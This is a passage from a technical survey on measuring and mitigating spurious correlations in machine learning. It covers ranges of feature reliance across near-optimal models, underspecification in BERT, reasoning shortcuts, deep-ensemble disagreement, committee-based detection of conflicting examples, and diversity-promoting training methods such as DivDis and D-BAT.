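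The lower end is computed in a similar way, with γ multiplying e_orig instead, but it is often easier to compute. Under mild conditions both losses can have positive weights, so each step amounts to ordinary training on a larger, reweighted sample that includes the shuffled examples. The upper end needs a negative weight on the shuffled loss, so the search is for predictors that do well on real examples and badly on shuffled ones. This search can be intractable even where ordinary training is easy, which is a problem for estimating spurious correlation because the upper end measures how far a predictor could exploit the feature.

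Linear regression with squared error is an exception, since each step in computing either end of the range is a quadratic problem with a known solution. Kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to a set of stored examples, is harder but feasible. For neural networks, Fisher and colleagues left computing both ends as an open problem.

They applied the kernel version to COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they fitted models to its published scores and computed how much a good imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one good imitation in the family relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which they could not check.

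For some simple families of models, newer algorithms can find the whole near-optimal set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists methods for sparse decision trees, additive models (which sum a separate score for each feature) and scoring systems with a few whole-number points. Most problems of reasonable size take minutes. With the complete set stored, a developer can compute the reliance of every member and find the lowest and highest values.

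The same paper shows how much reliance on a feature can vary between model families. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict loan defaults from credit histories supplied by FICO, a credit scoring company, and shuffled each feature in turn.

| Model | Test accuracy | Reliance on external risk score | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on revolving debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
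| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies differ by less than their standard errors or spreads across test splits, which are about two percentage points. Yet revolving debt is the most important of the three features for logistic regression and irrelevant to the additive model. If a family includes all four kinds of model and the tolerance is large enough to admit them all, the range for revolving debt must extend at least from 1.00 to 1.23.

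### What a sample of predictors misses

When nobody can compute the full range, the usual substitute is to train some predictors, keep the near-optimal ones, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them. Each of these predictors has a reliance within the true range, so apart from errors in measuring loss and reliance, the sampled range can be too narrow but never too wide. For example, if a developer trains ten predictors and all of them output c, the sampled range for s is [1, 1] at every tolerance.

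The number of predictors in a sample is a poor guide to how much of the set the sample covers. *Rashomon in the Streets* reports on 100 boosted-tree models and 116 graph neural networks trained to identify which object in a traffic scene caused a driver's action. All 100 tree models, but only 32 of the graph networks, reached the cutoff of 95% of the performance of the best model of their kind. The tree models performed within 2% of each other, which suggests that the training procedure is consistent. However, the same procedure may never reach other good tree models that rely on different features. Later methods address this by training networks to differ from each other.

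### Underspecification in a language model

Sampling can still show that reliance varies widely, even with a large network. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar performance on held-out data from the same source. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the most accurate predictor has to use the spurious feature.

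The range of reliance distinguishes these two cases. In a structural conflict, the lower end of the range is above 1 at zero tolerance, as for s under log loss. In an underspecified problem, some near-optimal predictors ignore the feature and others rely on it, as for s under error rate at a tolerance of 0.05. More data of the same kind would not resolve either case, but in the second a developer could avoid the feature with little or no loss of accuracy.

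One of their experiments used the 340-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model. They pretrained it five times on the same text from Wikipedia and books, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times, again with different seeds, to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 predictors did this about equally well, and their scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90.

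To test for reliance on gender, the researchers used each predictor to score how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" is to the same sentence about a woman and about a man. The difference between the two scores shows which gender the predictor associates with doctors. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in US labour statistics. A predictor without gendered associations would have a correlation near zero. Among the 100 predictors, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

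Performance on the main task was only weakly correlated with gendered association (rank correlation 0.21, 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.40), so a developer who picked the best predictor would not have avoided the association. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Predictors from the same pretraining run tended to have similar associations, so part of the variation was present before fine-tuning.

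D'Amour and colleagues describe this kind of test as conservative, since changing seeds does not explore the whole near-optimal set. None of the 100 sentence-similarity predictors had an association close to zero, but an equally good predictor without the association may exist. The experiment also does not show which dataset the association came from. The pretraining text is a likely source. If it is the source, a low or high value would be weak evidence about the sentence pairs used for fine-tuning.

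### When the core feature is missing from the data

All of these ranges can mislead if the dataset omits features that matter, even when the near-optimal set is complete. In the FICO data, the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance looks important when it is the only recorded feature. Once the analyst adds other features, its range of importance includes zero. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) introduced UNIVERSE, a method that bounds a feature's importance when relevant variables are missing.

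Let x be the recorded features and u the missing ones. The analyst wants to estimate how important a recorded feature is to g*(x, u), the function that gives the true average label for every combination of x and u. Fixing u at one value leaves a function of x alone, f_u(x). The analyst cannot observe these functions but assumes that each has an expected loss of at most ε_unobs on the recorded data. Every f_u then belongs to the set of predictors whose expected loss is within this limit, and the analyst can find this set without observing u.

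The method then widens the threshold to allow for sampling error and for the penalty on complex models that the search algorithms require. One problem remains. The importance of a feature to g* depends on how each f_u behaves on the examples that have that value of u, and nobody knows which examples those are. The analyst therefore also assumes a limit τ on how much importance can differ between those examples and the rest. With high probability, the true importance lies in

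[ lowest importance in the set − τ − α, highest importance in the set + τ + α ]

where α covers the error in estimating importance from a finite sample. Donnelly and colleagues mainly use the difference between the shuffled and original losses as their measure of importance, so zero means no reliance.

Suppose the two-feature dataset recorded s but not c. The best available rule outputs s, and shuffling s raises its error by 40 percentage points. An ordinary near-optimal set with a small tolerance gives the range [0.4, 0.4]. But the best rule with access to both features outputs c and does not use s. Fixing c makes that rule constant and therefore wrong half the time, so ε_unobs has to be 0.5. At that threshold the set contains the constant rules as well as s, and the range becomes [0, 0.4], which includes the correct value of 0 but also every value up to the largest importance s could have.

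Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering reoffending, student dropout, loan repayment and wine quality. They split each dataset in two, fitted a small decision tree to each half using different features, and replaced the labels with the trees' predictions, so the true importance of every feature was known. The unobserved variable was which half an example came from. On all four datasets, the intervals contained the true importance more often than the target of 80%, though they did so reliably only with all of the corrections. But the researchers supplied the true values of ε_unobs and τ, which an analyst with a real dataset would have to guess.

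Donnelly and colleagues then examined the external risk score in the FICO data, which every near-optimal tree relied on. The best tree had an error of 29%. If the analyst raises ε_unobs to 32%, the interval for the risk score includes zero, even with τ = 0. This shows that a fairly small amount of missing information could make the score unnecessary. It doesn't show that any feature a bank could collect contains this information, so the result is weaker than their conclusion that other, more interpretable features could easily replace the score.

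The same reasoning applies to a suspected spurious feature. If a developer finds that every good predictor relies on the background, this may be because the recorded input lacks a better feature. UNIVERSE can show how strong an assumption about missing information must be to overturn the finding, but the assumption has to come from outside the data.

### Counting unintended solutions exactly

In neurosymbolic tasks, developers can count the unintended solutions instead of sampling them. Neurosymbolic systems use a neural network to recognise concepts in the input, such as handwritten digits, and fixed logical rules to combine them. The training labels often cover only the final result, such as the sum of two digits, so the network can learn the wrong concepts and still get every sum right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

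*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the possible solutions as ways of assigning a concept to each digit. In its simplest example, the digits are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and training establishes only that the first and last sum to 3 and that the middle two do as well. There are 24 ways to give each digit a different concept.

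Eight of the assignments satisfy both sums. The concepts 0 and 3 must form one pair, and 1 and 2 the other. There are two ways to match these pairs to the sums, and each pair can go in either order, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One assignment is correct and the other seven are shortcuts. For example, a network could read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1. It would make no mistakes in training, but on a new task that required adding 1 and 3, it would output 5 instead of 4.

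These eight assignments are like a near-optimal set with zero tolerance, since they all fit the training labels perfectly. The count depends on the family, and rises to 16 if two digits may share a concept. MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Only the correct assignment satisfies these sums and gives each digit a different concept. If digits may share a concept, two shortcuts also satisfy the sums, one of which reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

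One check for shortcuts is to confirm that no two concepts can be swapped. Takemura and colleagues prove that every shortcut-free task with a different concept for each digit passes this check, but some tasks with shortcuts pass it too. If training establishes only that each of three digits is one more than the previous one, counting in a circle from 2 back to 0, then (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, because shifting all three concepts together breaks no rule. The task still passes the check because swapping any two concepts does break a rule.

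The exact method encodes the rules as a logic program and uses a solver to list every valid assignment. This can become very slow for large problems. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. The method needs explicit rules and a known correct assignment, and the count does not show how likely a network is to learn each shortcut.

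The list of valid assignments shows which extra labels would help. In the four-digit example, labelling the images of 0 reduces the eight candidates to two, and labelling the images of 1 then leaves only the correct one. In general, with r concepts and k shortcuts, the developer needs at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. In the worst case, the developer has to label every digit on which the valid assignments disagree.

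## What ensembles trained in the same way reveal

The simplest way to sample near-optimal networks is to train one architecture several times on the same data and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting networks form a deep ensemble, whose prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that deep ensembles are the usual standard for measuring how uncertain a network's predictions are. Most have about five members, because each additional member requires more computation and the benefit soon levels off. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the success of deep ensembles to the starting weights, because networks with different seeds settle in separate regions of low loss.

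Networks in separate regions can still rely on the same feature. Changing the seed also leaves the data fixed, so a deep ensemble misses variation that a different sample of examples would cause. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compares the two sources of variation by also retraining networks on resampled data, and finds that randomness in training appears to be the larger source.

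### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

Suppose an ensemble has M members and member m assigns probabilities p_m(x) to the labels of input x. Let p̄(x) be their average and H the entropy. The ensemble's total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(p̄(x)) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m(x)) + D(x)

The sum is the average uncertainty of the members, each taken alone. The remainder D measures their disagreement. It equals the average divergence of the members from their shared prediction,

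D(x) = (1/M) Σₘ Σᵧ p_m(y|x) log₂ [ p_m(y|x) / p̄(y|x) ]

which is zero if all members give the same probabilities and largest if each is certain of a different label. Many papers call the average aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) and D epistemic uncertainty (ignorance about the right model). Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this reading is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model family and the recorded features.

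In the two-feature example, an ensemble could have two members, one using only c and the other only s, each with confidence equal to its feature's true reliability (95% for c and 90% for s). The features indicate different labels on 14% of inputs.

| Members | D where c and s agree | D where c and s differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both use c | 0 | 0 |
| Both use s | 0 | 0 |
| One uses c, the other s | 0.01 bits | 0.62 bits |

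The members of an ensemble agree whether they all rely on the spurious feature or all ignore it, so agreement is no evidence that a dataset is clean. If some members rely on the spurious feature and others on the intended one, their separate error rates, such as 5% and 10%, give each feature's correlation with the label, but not which feature is spurious.

### Why members tend to share a shortcut

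Training with different seeds often fails to split an ensemble because every member has the same simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this on artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones. A single threshold on the simple feature predicted the label with 75% accuracy. The complex features predicted it perfectly, but to use one, a network had to divide that feature's values into seven alternating bands.

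Every network relied on the simple feature alone. The members misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks had the same 75% test accuracy as a single one. When all the features were equally complex and equally predictive, networks with different seeds learned different features, and ensembles of 5 and 10 improved test accuracy by about 15% and 20%. The members of a deep ensemble therefore learn different features when those features are about equally easy to learn, but a shortcut is usually much easier to learn than the core feature.

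Large models may have a further problem. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work showing that implicit weight sharing inside a large network can make nominally separate members behave like far fewer models.

### Disagreement as shortcut strength changes

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, measured both kinds of uncertainty while varying the strength of a planted shortcut. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of three small convolutional networks on 10,000 images. One shortcut coloured the whole image red, green or blue according to its class. The other added one coloured pixel in the top left corner. Each shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and the rest stayed black and white.

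The share s of training images with the colour cue varied, but the colour always matched the label when the cue was present. With three balanced classes, the cue provides s × log₂ 3 bits of information about the label, which allows a comparison with the information measures used for other datasets.

The researchers then showed the ensembles plain images of 0, a digit that was not one of the classes. They repeated each experiment three times and plotted the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence. The last column below shows the results of a separate test on plain images of the digits 1 to 9.

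| Shortcut | Share of images | Information (bits) | Uncertainty on zeros | Accuracy on plain digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | Both kinds vary widely | 97% |
| Colour | 50% | 0.79 | Some shift towards disagreement | 95% |
| Colour | 95% | 1.51 | Confident members, near-maximal disagreement | 67% |
| Colour | 100% | 1.58 | The same, on almost every image | 41% |
| Pixel | 50% | 0.79 | Similar to no shortcut | 87% |
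| Pixel | 95% | 1.51 | Like strong colour, but weaker | 67% |
| Pixel | 100% | 1.58 | Disagreement, then growing agreement | 68% |

With a strong colour shortcut, each member assigned near-certain probability to its answer, but the answers conflicted. This is probably because the members had learned to classify by colour, and training gave them no common rule for an uncoloured zero. At 100%, the training data contained no uncoloured images, so part of the effect may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the correlation.

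Ensembles of five showed the same tendency. Five members cannot all choose different labels when there are only three, so their highest possible score is 0.96, where 1 is complete disagreement. Disagreement was generally lower on plain images of the digits 1 to 9, which suggests that the members had learned something about shape, but it stayed high when the colour shortcut was perfect.

The results rule out disagreement as a general measure of a shortcut's strength. Adding the pixel to half the images produced about the same uncertainty as having no shortcut. When the pixel was in all of them, the members moved back towards agreement late in training, so a moderate level of disagreement could mean either a fairly strong shortcut or a perfect one. Colour and pixel produced different levels of disagreement even though they carried the same information at each share of images. Disagreement also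 changed with the number of training passes and the choice of test images.

A developer can draw a separate curve for each shortcut by planting it at known strengths, but only if they already know what the shortcut is, and in that case counting is easier. High disagreement is better treated as an imperfect warning. Wimmer and colleagues note that ambiguous data can also make members disagree, and that all members may learn the same shortcut and so agree.

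### The same correlation with easier and harder backgrounds

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) held the correlation fixed and varied how hard it was to learn. He placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs, giving each digit its own set of N backgrounds. Digits shared no backgrounds, so the background always identified the digit and the correlation was complete for every N, at log₂ 10 or 3.3 bits. A larger N made the correlation harder to learn because the network had more backgrounds to memorise.

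Hidayat tested the networks in two ways. The shuffled test put backgrounds from training behind the wrong digits, and the other test used photographs that were not in the training data. For the shuffled test, he also measured the background-follow rate, which is the share of images on which the network predicts the digit that the background was paired with in training.

| Backgrounds per digit | Test | Accuracy, 1 network | Accuracy, 8 networks |
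|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | Unseen | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Shuffled | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With very few backgrounds per digit, the follow rate was close to 100% and adding members did not help, because they all made the same mistake. With 32 or more backgrounds, a single network already had over 91% accuracy on the shuffled test. The ensemble helped most in between. At N = 8 the gain was 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8), most of it from the second member. Members probably also disagree most at intermediate N, since accuracy varied most between random subsets of the ensemble in that range.

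The follow rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. Hidayat computed it after averaging the members, so it does not show whether each network relied less on the background or whether their errors cancelled out. The 16.3% also slightly overstates reliance on the background, because the shuffle must have left some digits on their own backgrounds. Otherwise, the ensemble's accuracy and follow rate could not add up to 104.7%.

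At N = 4, the ensemble gained 21.9 points on unseen backgrounds but only 4.6 on shuffled ones. Averaging helps less on shuffled backgrounds because they are familiar and give all members the same wrong answer, whereas unseen backgrounds leave the members without a shared answer, as the plain zeros did for Wimmer and colleagues. Hidayat relies mainly on the shuffled test because the unseen photographs also change the input in other ways.

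Architecture and loss mattered as much as the number of members. At N = 8, two larger networks reached only 13.0% and 26.6% on the shuffled test, probably because they could memorise more backgrounds. Training the small network with cross-entropy (the usual log loss) instead of squared error lowered its accuracy by 33.1 points. These results varied even though the spurious correlation was complete in every case, so neither an ensemble's accuracy nor its gain over one network can be used to estimate the extent of the correlation.

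### Prediction depth and ensemble entropy

If all members share an easy shortcut, the ease itself may give it away. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured ease with prediction depth, the number of layers a trained network needs before its answer for an image settles. At each layer k, they found the 29 training images with the most similar internal activations and let them vote on the label. If f_k(x) is the outcome of the vote, then

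PD(x) = min { k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) for all i > k }

Images that the network classifies from a simple cue have a low depth. For example, a white patch that marked the class of handwritten Japanese characters lowered the average depth from 5.25 to 1.06.

Differences in depth also help predict when networks trained from different seeds will disagree. Murali and colleagues stacked two pictures in each image, with the lower as the core feature and the upper as a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly. They then blanked out the upper picture and tested the network on the lower one.

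| Upper picture (average depth) | Lower picture (average depth) | Accuracy on lower picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% ± 0.3 |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% ± 3.0 |
| Characters with a patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% ± 20.0 |

The correlation was complete in all three cases. The four runs differed considerably only in the last case, where the depths were closest, because some seeds led to the core feature and others to the patch. A deep ensemble would have shown little disagreement in the other two cases, even though the runs in one of them had learned almost nothing but the shortcut.

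In the most realistic test, Murali and colleagues trained a 121-layer network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis. The network ranked a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one 94% of the time when the patient with the condition had a drain, but only 74% of the time when they did not. The average depth at which predictions settled was 53 in a dataset where every patient with the condition had a drain, and 75 in one where none did. Predictions for many images settled suspiciously early for a diagnosis that radiologists find difficult, and heatmaps of those early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks.

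The researchers compared this with an ensemble of much smaller networks, each with one convolutional layer. They averaged the entropy of the members' outputs and treated images with low average entropy as easy. This average is the first part of the decomposition and does not measure disagreement between members. On the Japanese characters, an even simpler linear ensemble had worked well. Its average entropy was 1.04 without the patch and 0.107 with it. On the X-rays, the convolutional ensemble exposed simple artefacts but missed the drains.

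To find out why, the researchers trained the same small architecture to detect drains directly, on X-rays from another collection. It scored 0.58 on the ranking measure, where guessing gives 0.5. The ensemble had missed the drains because its members could barely detect them. This is a limit of the model family and is little evidence about ensembles in general, since the researchers did not try an ensemble of large networks, citing the cost.

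Low depth does not prove that a feature is spurious, because some core features are easy too. Ordinary digits, for example, have an average depth of 2.2. A person still has to look at the easy images and decide whether the cue is legitimate.

### Committees whose errors point to conflicting examples

The tendency to share a shortcut can help identify the examples that conflict with it. If most members rely on the background, those members will all misclassify the images with an unusual background, so shared errors indicate which examples conflict. Nam and colleagues had used a single network for this purpose, trained with a loss that amplifies its early, easy predictions so that it follows the shortcut.

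Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, found that a single biased classifier is unreliable for identifying examples that conflict with the spurious correlation. When they trained such classifiers on CelebA to recognise hair colour, the share of conflicting examples among the misclassified examples varied by up to four percentage points with the starting weights, and strongly with the learning rate.

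They replaced the single classifier with a committee. For CelebA it had 40 small classifiers, each trained on a random subset of size 300. Such subsets contain few conflicting examples, so most members learn the shortcut, while the differences between subsets keep the members from being identical. All members shared a fixed feature extractor that had learned from the images without labels. The committee then gave each training example a weight based on how many of its m members classified it correctly:

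w(x) = 1 / (number correct / m + α)

With the paper's α of 0.02, an example has a weight of 0.98 if every member gets it right, 1.9 if half do, and 50 if none do. A main classifier trained with these weights therefore concentrates on the errors that the members share.

| Source of the weights on CelebA | Worst-group accuracy of the main classifier |
|---|---|
| No weights | 38.5% |
| 1 classifier, full training set | 64.1% |
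| 40 classifiers, full training set | 78.0% |
| 40 classifiers, random subsets | 81.3% |
| The same, also learning from the main classifier | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement over a single classifier came from using 40 classifiers. Resampling added 3.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs of the committee without resampling. Kim and colleagues also compared the committee with an ordinary deep ensemble of five whole networks, which scored 77.2%. The two differ in size and features, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of resampling.

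### From flagged examples to an estimate

Kim and colleagues used the committee to train a better classifier. A developer could also count the examples that most members get wrong and use their share to estimate q, the share of conflicting examples. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) calls q the bias ratio and, like Kim and colleagues, assumes nobody has identified the spurious feature in advance.

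In the two-feature example, a committee whose members all output s gets 10% of the examples wrong, and φ = 1 − 2q gives the correct correlation, 0.8. If the members all output c, the count is 5% and the formula gives 0.9, the correlation of the core feature. The count therefore measures the correlation of whatever feature the members share, spurious or not.

Label errors add to the count. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, a committee that follows the spurious feature perfectly will flag

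q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η

of the examples. With balanced labels and η = 2%, this gives the following results.

| True q | Share flagged | Mislabelled share of ordinary flagged examples | True φ | Estimated φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 16% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 67% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The third column shows the share of the committee's flagged examples that have a spurious feature matching the true label and were flagged only because the recorded label is wrong. The error in φ is small throughout, but the count of conflicting examples is nearly three times too high when such examples are rare. Under complete correlation, the count is above zero even though the data contain no conflicting examples.

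Hard examples cause errors in both directions. A committee may misclassify a blurred image whose background is typical, and it may miss conflicting examples that are only mildly unusual. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a score based on treating conflicting examples somewhat like mislabelled ones. In a dataset of faces where most young people are women and most old people are men, the score was high for boys and very elderly women but lower for elderly women who look younger.

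The count also depends on the threshold the developer chooses. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) flags every example to which a biased model assigns less than a chosen probability of the recorded label, so a higher threshold flags more. It trains this model only briefly, while the model still relies on the shortcut, because a network trained for longer can memorise the conflicting examples and stop getting them wrong. Kim and colleagues' committee also changes during training, but because it learns from the main classifier and gradually loses its bias. That helps the main classifier, but a developer who wants a count should take it before the committee starts learning from the main classifier.

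*Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) points out that real datasets also contain neutral examples, which fit neither category because they have no biased feature, like the uncoloured digits in Wimmer and colleagues' experiment. A committee still classifies each one correctly or incorrectly, so a count puts it in one group or the other.

The resulting error can be large in CelebA, where blond men and dark-haired women are both conflicting examples. But Kim and colleagues counted only blond men as conflicting when they analysed the committee's precision, because the classifiers were less biased about dark hair. A count of shared errors would therefore miss many of the dark-haired women and make the correlation look stronger than it is.

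A developer can correct the count by inspecting random samples of the flagged and unflagged examples:

q = (share flagged × share of these that conflict) + (share unflagged × share of these that conflict)

The second term matters even if conflicts are rare among unflagged examples, because unflagged examples usually far outnumber flagged ones. The correction requires someone to recognise the spurious feature in the samples, and one way to find it is to look at what the flagged examples have in common.

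## Training predictors to use different features

When networks trained from different seeds all rely on the same shortcut, a developer can train the ensemble with an extra loss term that penalises its members for being alike. Some methods compare how sensitive the members are to changes in the input, and others compare the labels they give to unlabelled examples.

### How often two features disagree

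In the two-feature example, the rule that outputs c and the rule that outputs s disagree when exactly one of the features is wrong. On inputs like the training data, this happens with probability

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%

If a fair coin flip sets the value of s, the rules disagree on half of all inputs. Under complete correlation, both features equal the label in every training example, so the rules never disagree on the training data. To tell the rules apart by their predictions, a developer needs other inputs where the features differ, but these inputs don't need labels. For example, an animal detector and a background detector would classify a photograph of a cow on a beach differently, even if the photograph has no label.

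When the correlation is incomplete, the training data contain some inputs on which the features predict different labels. But the ordinary loss trains every member of the ensemble to predict the recorded label on those inputs, which discourages disagreement. Methods that compare predictions therefore still use a separate unlabelled set, as they do when the correlation is complete.

### Orthogonal input gradients

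Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare members by their input gradients. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much a predictor's score f(x) changes when each input value changes slightly. For two predictors f₁ and f₂, the penalty at a training example x is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

L_indep = (∇f₁(x) · ∇f₂(x))² / (‖∇f₁(x)‖² ‖∇f₂(x)‖²)

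The penalty is 1 if the gradients are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. When they are at right angles, very small random changes to the input move the two scores independently.

If c and s are treated as numbers, a predictor that uses only c has the gradient (1, 0) and one that uses only s has the gradient (0, 1), so the penalty between them is zero. The predictor that combines both features by Bayes' rule weights them by their log odds, 2.94 for c and 2.20 for s. The penalty between it and the predictor that uses only s is 0.36.

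Photographs have thousands of input values, which makes the penalty easy to avoid. One member could read the left half of the background and another the right half. Their gradients would be at right angles although both rely on the background. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty:

L_manifold = ‖proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²

Here proj projects the gradient onto the data manifold, the directions in which natural images vary. The method learns these directions beforehand from unlabelled images. Suppose the two halves of a background always brighten and darken together. A predictor that uses only the left half has the gradient (1, 0), whose projection is (0.5, 0.5), so it incurs a penalty of 0.5, while one that uses both halves equally incurs none. The background varies in only one natural direction, so a second member of the ensemble has to use features outside the background.

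The full loss for M members is

Σₓ [ (1/M) Σₘ ℓ(fₘ(x), y) + (λ₁/M²) Σₘ Σₖ L_indep(fₘ, fₖ) + (λ₂/M) Σₘ L_manifold(fₘ) ]

where ℓ is the usual loss and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. Afterwards, the developer can drop both penalties and fine-tune each member on masked images that show it only the pixels to which it is the most sensitive member.

The main test used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each picture came from one of two classes, and in training all four always matched the label. Each of four test sets kept one picture matched to the label and randomised the other three. The table shows the accuracy of the best member on each test set.

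| Method | Members | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty only | 1,024 | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Both penalties | 8 | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 8 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained directly on each test task | – | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training found only the digit and scored about 50% on the other three sets. With the gradient penalty alone, members relied on one or a few pixels each, as in the example of the divided background. The combined method found all four pictures with far fewer members. However, it used unlabelled images that included the test images and covered every combination of the four pictures. A developer may not have such images.

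On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, Teney and colleagues kept a trained network's features fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary classifiers had 68.4% accuracy on slides from a new hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of 12 classifiers trained with both penalties reached 81.6%, so the fixed features contained useful information that ordinary training had not used. Accuracy on the training hospitals did not predict which classifier would do best at the new one.

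The method cannot fine-tune a feature extractor that all members share, because the extractor could copy one feature into several channels and give each member its own copy. Image size can also be a problem. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested an earlier gradient method that has no manifold penalty. When they doubled the width and height of the collages, the method's members found only the digit.

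### Independent heads on unlabelled data

Lee and colleagues propose a method called DivDis, which compares predictions instead of gradients. It trains one network with a shared feature extractor and several output layers, called heads. Each training step uses a batch of labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled ones from the setting where the predictor will be used. The loss is

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

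CE(fᵢ) is the log loss of head i on the labelled batch. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on the unlabelled batch, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The last term measures how far the proportions of labels a head predicts are from the expected proportions p(y). Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabelled example the same label. A final stage selects one head, which usually requires only a few labelled examples from the new setting.

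The loss encourages independence rather than disagreement because a head that always outputs the opposite of another disagrees with it everywhere but uses the same feature. Mutual information is as high for opposite predictions as for identical ones, so the loss penalises both.

Lee and colleagues removed all the conflicting examples from Waterbirds to create complete correlations, and used the original validation images as the unlabelled set. DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Selecting the better member of an ordinary ensemble in the same way raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the improvement came from training the heads to differ.

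DivDis did less well on the original CelebA task, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. A method that retrains on the first model's errors reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy. DivDis scored 55.0% with either kind of tuning, which is an advantage when group labels are unavailable.

### Members trained in sequence to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains members one at a time. The first predictor, h₁, comes from ordinary training. The second, h₂, minimises its loss on the labelled data plus α times the following penalty, averaged over unlabelled examples:

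A(x) = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0 for input x, and the other terms are defined similarly. The bracket is the probability that the two members disagree if each draws its label at random from its own probabilities. If both are 99% confident, the penalty (with natural logarithms) is 0.02 when they predict different labels and 3.9 when they predict the same one. For each further member, the penalty is averaged over its pairings with all earlier members.

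Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case where two binary features, c and s, both equal the label throughout the training data. The first predictor outputs c, and the unlabelled set contains only inputs where c and s differ. The second predictor must then match c on the training data and differ from it on the unlabelled data, which it can do only by outputting s.

The method was tested with an ensemble of two members. Three of the datasets were deliberately built with a complete correlation. One of these used coloured digits, and the other two placed a digit above another picture. The table shows the accuracy of the better member, selected with labelled validation data. In the last column, the unlabelled examples came from a different source than the test examples.

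| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, same source | D-BAT, different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
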